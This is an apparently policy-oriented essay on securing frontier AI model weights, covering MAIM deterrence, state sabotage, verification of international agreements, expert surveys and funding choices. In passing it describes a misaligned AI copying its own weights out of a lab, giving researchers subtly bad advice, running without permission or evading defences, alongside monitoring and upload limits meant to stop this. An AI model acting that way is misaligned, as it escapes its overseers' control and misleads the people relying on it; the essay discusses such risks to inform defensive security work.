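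### When theft fails, a rival may attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would hold back from trying to dominate others through AI because it would expect them to sabotage its project, at first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles.

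If they are right, strong security could be dangerous:

1. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to dominate it will try to prevent that.
2. As long as it can steal the model or quietly damage the project, it has options short of war.
3. Strong security removes those options.
4. So strong security makes an armed attack more likely.

Several authors support parts of this argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a decisive model there. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

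In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the researcher Oscar Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue the top security level. Weaker security would let countries see more of each other's AI projects and make cyberattacks more effective, so they would have less need for missiles. Theft could also remove the motive for an attack. If China could keep stealing American models while AI was improving rapidly, it might never fall far enough behind to feel threatened, though it might lack the chips to make full use of the models.

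Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives a 25% chance that MAIM works as a brake. On the same figures, the chance that China acts and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. If the possibility of theft halved the chance that China expects to be left powerless, that 17% would fall to about 8%. These are one person's guesses, but they show why someone might value imperfect security.

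### Would vulnerability keep the peace?

The objection assumes that states are calmer when they can sabotage each other's AI. Critics of MAIM doubt this, partly because nobody has agreed on what would justify an attack. Nuclear deterrence had a clear trigger, the launch of a weapon, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a country could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

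Rivals would also have to know how far along a project was. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and have enough ability to sabotage them. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

Sabotage may not stop a project either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly.

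Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fear and poor information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think states can deter each other without precise limits, as the United States does by leaving unclear which cyberattacks might provoke a nuclear response. They propose fully automated AI research as the limit, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and respond.

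Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, reaches the opposite conclusion about security. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, and that MAIM does the opposite of what kept that peace by making first strikes routine. Mazarr proposes that the United States disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little, and promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict partly by making the AI industry more resilient.

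Mazarr's argument works best if AI advances gradually and no single breakthrough gives one country control. If a breakthrough could do that, hardened data centres would protect the state that was about to win, and its rival would have more reason to panic. In either case, the change to strong security could be risky, because a government that expected a rival's labs to become secure in 2029 would have a reason to steal or attack before then.

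However, a lab can protect its weights without making its data centre indestructible or invisible. An upload limit prevents a large theft over the network but doesn't stop anyone from cutting the power lines. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. A lab could do that and still protect its weights. The objection is therefore much stronger against secret, fortified sites than against preventing theft. It still partly applies to preventing theft, because a state that fears falling behind may want a copy of the model as well as the ability to destroy it.

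### Agreements need weights that stay put

States could also reduce the danger by agreeing on limits to AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, while keeping today's safe uses. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce if models were easy to steal, because inspectors can count chips and buildings but not secret copies of a file.

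Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how security would help. To check how a country uses a model, inspectors would need to know about every running copy. A promising approach would go like this:

1. The countries find and register the relevant AI chips, through physical inspections or features in the chips that report their location.
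2. Strong security keeps the weights inside a known data centre.
3. Inspectors monitor that data centre closely.

A related device could restrict training. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. This closely resembles an upload limit, so labs that install such limits to stop thieves would gain experience with equipment that a treaty might need.

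Inspections could also expose the secrets that labs are trying to protect. Confidential computing might let two countries test a model without either seeing the other's sensitive data, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against states. They list protecting weights among the measures that developers need to start early.

Security can't produce an agreement by itself. Scher and Thiergart observe that strong security and export controls might let the United States manage frontier AI through domestic law for a while, without an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary states would accept inspections only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage could provide that pressure. A country that secured its labs and also refused inspections would deny its rivals the reassurance they could get from spying or inspections. To avoid this, governments should negotiate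 access for inspectors while labs are still strengthening their security.

### A dangerous model in safe hands

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If misalignment is the main danger from advanced AI, and such a model can do its full harm in the hands of the lab that built it, then even perfect security against theft would not remove that danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misaligned AI taking over as one of five possible catastrophes. Another is that humans gradually lose control even though each AI does what its users want, and preventing theft would do little to stop that either.

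But theft can make misalignment more dangerous. If a lab discovers a dangerous flaw, it can switch off its own copies but not a thief's. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the lab has a 60% chance of finding the problem in time. The risk of disaster is 4%. If a thief also runs the model and has only a 20% chance of finding the problem, and the two searches are independent, both find it only 12% of the time, and the risk rises to 8.8%.

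In this example, the overall risk would be 7.6% with a 75% chance of theft and about 4.7% with a 15% chance. Better security therefore removes a good part of the risk, but even perfect security would leave the original 4%. The lab can reduce that remainder only by making its models safer and getting better at noticing when something is wrong.

Some security measures also work directly against a misaligned model. An upload limit stops an AI agent from sending its own weights out of the lab, just as it stops a spy from stealing them. It doesn't prevent harm that requires moving little data, such as a model giving researchers subtly bad advice.

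### Keeping out criminals but not states

How much weight each objection deserves depends on whom the security keeps out.

| Objection | Criminals | Rival labs | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages racing | No, because they aren't in the race | Somewhat, by protecting a commercial lead | Yes |
| Concentrates power | Hardly | Yes, if few labs have comparable models | Yes |
| Hides the lab's conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
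| Provokes sabotage or strikes | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Leaves misalignment unsolved | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There is no good case for letting criminals steal a frontier model. Guarding against them still makes labs more secretive, but outside auditors can reduce that drawback. The objection that models may be misaligned shows only that security is not enough. The serious objections are to securing models against states, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want labs to secure their weights against terrorists and insiders, but not against superpowers.

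That compromise is attractive but may not last. It relies on states being much better at hacking than criminals, and cheap hacking agents are narrowing that gap, especially as open-weight models catch up. If a lab leaves a weakness that only Chinese intelligence could exploit in 2026, a criminal group might be able to exploit it in 2027.

A state that steals a model also has to protect its copy. If a state had a 75% chance of stealing a model and then a 20% chance of losing its copy to someone else, third parties would have a 15% chance of getting the model this way, even if the original lab kept every criminal out. Inspections and agreed limits would be a safer way to reassure a rival state than leaving it able to steal the weights.

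## Deciding how much effort security deserves

Even if securing labs would make the world somewhat safer, it may not be the best use of the next donation, engineer or act of Congress. The same money and people could go to alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, or to testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The case for putting security first

Brundage calls security the highest priority in AI policy, partly because it is so far behind. In January 2025, independent experts thought that even if labs tried hard, they would need years before they could stop China or Russia. The reported ratings suggest that labs are still well short of that. But the lag justifies more spending only if money would close it, which pessimists dispute.

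Brundage also argues that other rules depend on security: "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place." If anyone can steal a model, a regulator doesn't know which organisations to talk to about safe practices. Developers also can't make a model controllable while strangers are poisoning its data. This argument is strong for the most capable models, but only while their lead lasts. Comparable Chinese models have been arriving about seven months later, and American rules don't bind their developers.

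The third argument, about lead times, is that AI can take over safety research later more easily than it can speed up chips, buildings and clearances. That supports starting early on those slow parts of security, but not spending more on software security, which AI will speed up too. The argument also depends on each model being safe enough to help make the next one safer, so some alignment work has to come early as well.

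### The case against

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues for more security work but lists several objections that Chaver calls reasonable. A superintelligent AI could evade any protection, so perhaps only alignment matters. Security may be intractable because of its cost or because attackers can talk people into helping them. Other fields may be smaller and at least as important. Better security might also concentrate power or provoke a first strike.

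The objection about superintelligence doesn't account for the period before superintelligence exists. Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could yield "millions of person-years" of work, some of it on alignment. A lab could use those months better if no rival had a stolen copy of its AI. So even someone who thinks alignment is the only lasting solution has a reason to want good security for a while.

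Chaver adds that security problems are well defined, that many of the techniques already exist, and that they would still work if a new kind of AI replaced today's language models. Much research into models' inner workings might no longer apply after such a change. The claim that security problems are well defined holds better for defending against criminals than against states, because a lab can't count the state thefts it failed to detect.

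*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough comparison of security with other research. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of work from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability, and 53 responded, mostly specialists in machine learning or computer science. "Importance" meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. "Tractability" meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

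| Area of work | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Access control and safer interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |

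The experts considered security about as important as the most promising areas but much harder to advance with $10 million. They said the same of getting models to reveal what they know, a central problem in alignment. They therefore favoured cheap testing and monitoring over hard engineering in both security and alignment. For the hard security problems, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years.

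The low scores for tractability are weak evidence, though they are consistent with what security specialists say about cost and time. With four raters, one person changing a score from 5 to 1 would lower the average by a full point.

### How many people already work on it

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to five neglected problems, and that their combined effort equals 40 to 60 people working full-time. Chaver also breaks this estimate down by problem, splitting the first problem in two.

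| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Keeping weights and algorithms from being stolen | 30–40 |
| Preventing tampering with models | 30–50 |
| Controlling who may use powerful models, and stopping stolen ones from running at scale | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres are computing | 20–30 |
| Using AI workers safely when nobody can fully trust them | 5–15 |
| Preventing, detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

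The rows add up to between 88 and 150 people. By comparison, Chaver counts 150 to 200 people working on securing critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and 120 to 150 working on securing code that AI writes.

These counts are very rough. Chaver listed organisations, guessed how many people at each one worked on relevant projects, and probably missed independent and unpublished work. About 100 specialists have contributed to the SL5 Task Force's plan alone, at least twice as many as Chaver counted across all work on preventing theft. The two figures may differ because of timing or because Chaver counted only significant contributions.

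The count also covers only work on the most extreme risks, so it leaves out most of the labs' ordinary security staff. At $500,000 per person, 40 to 60 full-time people would cost $20 million to $30 million a year, far less than the $100 million to $200 million that ASL-3 security might cost one large lab. The neglected area is preparation for the strongest attackers, rather than the labs' computer security as a whole.

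### Two rankings that disagree

The *AI Security Priorities* study, which Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, compares security projects with one another. It reached its rankings in stages:

1. Researchers interviewed five experts, out of 30 invited, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects.
2. Fourteen people at a workshop added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society.
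3. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take.
4. The researchers counted existing efforts on each project.
5. They converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and averaged them. To get cost-effectiveness, they divided average importance by effort multiplied by one more than the number of existing efforts.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
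|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence for labs about threats | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing labs and AI systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Government help with vetting staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Specifications for top-level test attacks | 18.00 | 1.27 |
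| Online hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The workshop rated confidential computing almost five times as important as the online hub, but the hub scored about a hundred times better on cost-effectiveness. In the original scores, only the auditing protocols ranked in the top ten on both measures.

The order within each list is less certain than the decimal scores make it look. If one of the 14 raters moves a project from 4 to 5, its average on the converted scale rises by 6.4 points. Only 11.7 points separate the first and tenth most important projects, so two such votes could have reversed them. The formula also assumes that existing efforts split the value of a project equally. That makes sense for guidance documents, since many hubs for them would be redundant, but not for hardware that several companies have to develop together.

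Small donors should prefer the cost-effectiveness list because they can finish the projects on it. A government that followed only that list would publish many useful documents but build no defenses that could stop a state attacker.

Some of the study's authors have a financial interest in its recommendations, and they disclose it in detail. Three work for Irregular, which sells test attacks, security assessments and audits to labs and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and hold equity in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the study. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells monitoring for AI agents. The recommendations on auditing, test attacks, standards and public-private partnerships could enlarge Irregular's market, and those on managing AI agents could help Watertight AI.

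RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias, and the outside experts' scores determined the rankings. Auditing protocols and test-attack specifications came second and third on cost-effectiveness, but a funder should still want support for them from people with no financial stake in them. Auditing has some support of this kind, since Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for independent audits.

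### A simple model of the benefit

The benefit of preventing theft depends on three quantities:

benefit = harm from a theft × fall in the probability of theft × share of the harm that would not arrive by another route

The last factor is the share of the harm that would not have happened anyway through distillation, departing researchers, open-weight models or thefts from other labs. If a measure lowers the probability of theft by 20 percentage points and this share is 50%, the measure avoids 10% of the harm (0.2 × 0.5). If the share is 20%, it avoids 4%.

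All these numbers are illustrative. The next table changes one belief at a time, starting from a harm of 100 units, a fall of 20 points and a share of 50%, which together give a benefit of 10 units.

| Belief | Low value and benefit | High value and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of theft | 2 points: 1 unit | 34 points: 17 units |
| Share that would not arrive anyway | 10%: 2 units | 90%: 18 units |
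| Harm from a theft | 10 units: 1 unit | 1,000 units: 100 units |

Someone as pessimistic as jbash might expect a fall of about 2 points, while the strict upload limit in the earlier example achieved a fall of 34 points. A share of 10% might fit a public model that competitors will soon match, and 90% might fit an unreleased research model. The harm ranges from the loss of a short commercial lead to the theft of a model that greatly speeds up AI research.

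How much effort security deserves depends most on beliefs about harm, which are also the beliefs with the least evidence behind them. They matter a great deal when choosing between security and other causes. But they don't affect the choice between two ways to protect the same model, because the harm at stake is the same, so people who disagree completely about catastrophe could still agree on which defence to buy.

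The share depends heavily on what other labs do. If only one of the four equally exposed labs in the earlier example improves, the other labs' weakness alone reduces the share to about an eighth. If all four improve equally, the benefit is about nine times as large for four times the effort.

The model also allows a rough comparison between security and alignment research. In the earlier example of an AI with a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, a theft raised the risk of disaster by 4.8 percentage points. Lowering the probability of theft by 20 percentage points, with a share of 50%, would lower that risk by about half a percentage point (4.8 × 0.2 × 0.5). Alignment research would have the same effect if it lowered the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 9.4%.

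Nobody knows which would cost less, so a reader who worries mainly about misalignment should not assume that security comes first. Security deserves more weight if the main worry is hostile states or criminals, because a thief can retrain a well-behaved model to do harm.

### What each kind of optimist and pessimist should fund

| Belief | Where extra effort should go | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
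| Known methods can keep weights from states | Confidential computing, safe interfaces, pilot data centres | Protecting most algorithmic secrets |
| Strong measures will fail, or labs won't adopt them | Detecting thefts and limiting the damage afterwards | Full SL5 facilities |
| Rivals will get most of the value anyway | Common standards, unreleased models, protection against tampering | Costly protection for models already on sale |
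| AI will soon make security easy | Logs, chips, buildings and vetting | Proving or rewriting old code by hand |
| A superintelligence will escape any defence | Alignment, and monitoring AI agents while people still can | Defences that would be ready only after superintelligence arrives |

People who are pessimistic about preventing theft can still fund many measures that limit its harm. If theft is 75% likely, making each theft a third less harmful reduces expected harm as much as lowering the probability to 50%, before accounting for other ways a dangerous ability could spread. Some of these measures also help however the ability spreads. For example, a hospital that installs patches within hours is safer from attacks that use a stolen model, a distilled one or one that its developer published. Optimists should value this work too, because the defences they rely on may fail.

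A few measures, such as a strict upload limit for unreleased models, are worthwhile on nearly all these views. Suppose a sceptic thinks the limit would work only half as well as in the earlier example, and that 80% of the harm would arrive by another route anyway. The limit would still avoid 3.4% of the harm (0.17 × 0.2) with little disruption to research. It would also hinder an AI that tried to copy itself out.

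A short list of people who can approve transfers belongs in the same group. So do activity records that neither staff nor AI agents can edit, because they help against spies, tampering and misbehaving AI. Independent tests and published trials of how much security slows research would help show which side is right. People who think theft keeps the peace between states would still object to the upload limit, but they also have reason to want protection against criminals and tampering.

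### Choices for a funder

At $500,000 per person per year, $10 million would pay for ten people for two years. That is far too little for a shielded data centre, but it would add 17 to 25% to the number of people Chaver counted in the field. The money would do the most good on problems that only a handful of people work on, such as stopping AI systems that run without permission, and on designs that every lab can use.

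Brundage wants the shared designs for safe interfaces to come with worked examples, such as one showing how to protect Meta's Llama models on ordinary AI chips. The big chip and cloud companies already spend heavily on confidential computing, so a donor could add more by paying for independent attempts to break it.

Policy research can also have a large effect for its cost. Chaver notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to RAND's 2024 report in their safety policies. IAPS first publicly promoted chips that report their location, an idea that later appeared in the White House's AI Action Plan and became an Nvidia feature. These are hand-picked successes, and citing RAND's levels has not brought any lab to SL5. Chaver finds a bigger shortage of organisations that turn such proposals into working technology. Start-ups could fill part of that gap, but few customers will pay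 for SL5 today.

### Choices for a lab

A lab should start with the measures that hardly slow its work, and apply them first to its unreleased research model. It should then order the chips and buildings that stronger protection requires. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab can reach SL4 with its own money in two to three years, so a lab waiting for government help with SL5 can do a lot in the meantime.

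A lab should push for rules on the disruptive measures that also apply to its competitors, and publish how much its own trials of those measures cost and how much they reduced productivity.

### Choices for a government

Governments should concentrate on what labs can't do themselves, such as sharing secret intelligence, giving legal authority for deeper vetting, and testing labs' defences by attacking them as a hostile state would. Gekker and colleagues think SL5 would take at least five years and active government support, which is longer than the SL5 Task Force expects. A government that wants SL5 to be an option in the early 2030s would have to start funding pilot sites now.

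A deterrence strategy needs no new technology and could start sooner. Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, mostly classified plan for responding to different attacks, and a shorter public warning that stealing weights could lead to penalties such as sanctions. The warning would need to leave the government some discretion, since it may know who was responsible without being able to prove it publicly. A public warning might also draw attention to how valuable and poorly protected the models are. Deterrence can't do much about a theft that nobody detects, so it should accompany better monitoring.

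Common minimum standards may be the most valuable step, because the benefit is much greater when every lab improves. Independent auditors should check that labs meet the standards.

### Choices for a security engineer

Chaver thinks the field most needs people who know AI hardware and infrastructure, people who can write standards, and mid-career security engineers from labs, large cloud companies or national security. A job at a lab is the most direct way to help but tends to involve urgent, short-term work. People outside labs can develop defences that labs will need later, provided lab staff help make them usable.

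Karnofsky advises people to choose by personal fit when estimates of impact are so uncertain. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through marriage to one of its co-founders, but this advice doesn't favour Anthropic over other employers. The advice suits security well because Chaver finds that the skills needed for different security problems overlap enough for an engineer to switch if one proves intractable. For example, a chip specialist would probably do more good working on secure data centre hardware than on another tool for monitoring employees, and could later move to verifying what data centres compute.
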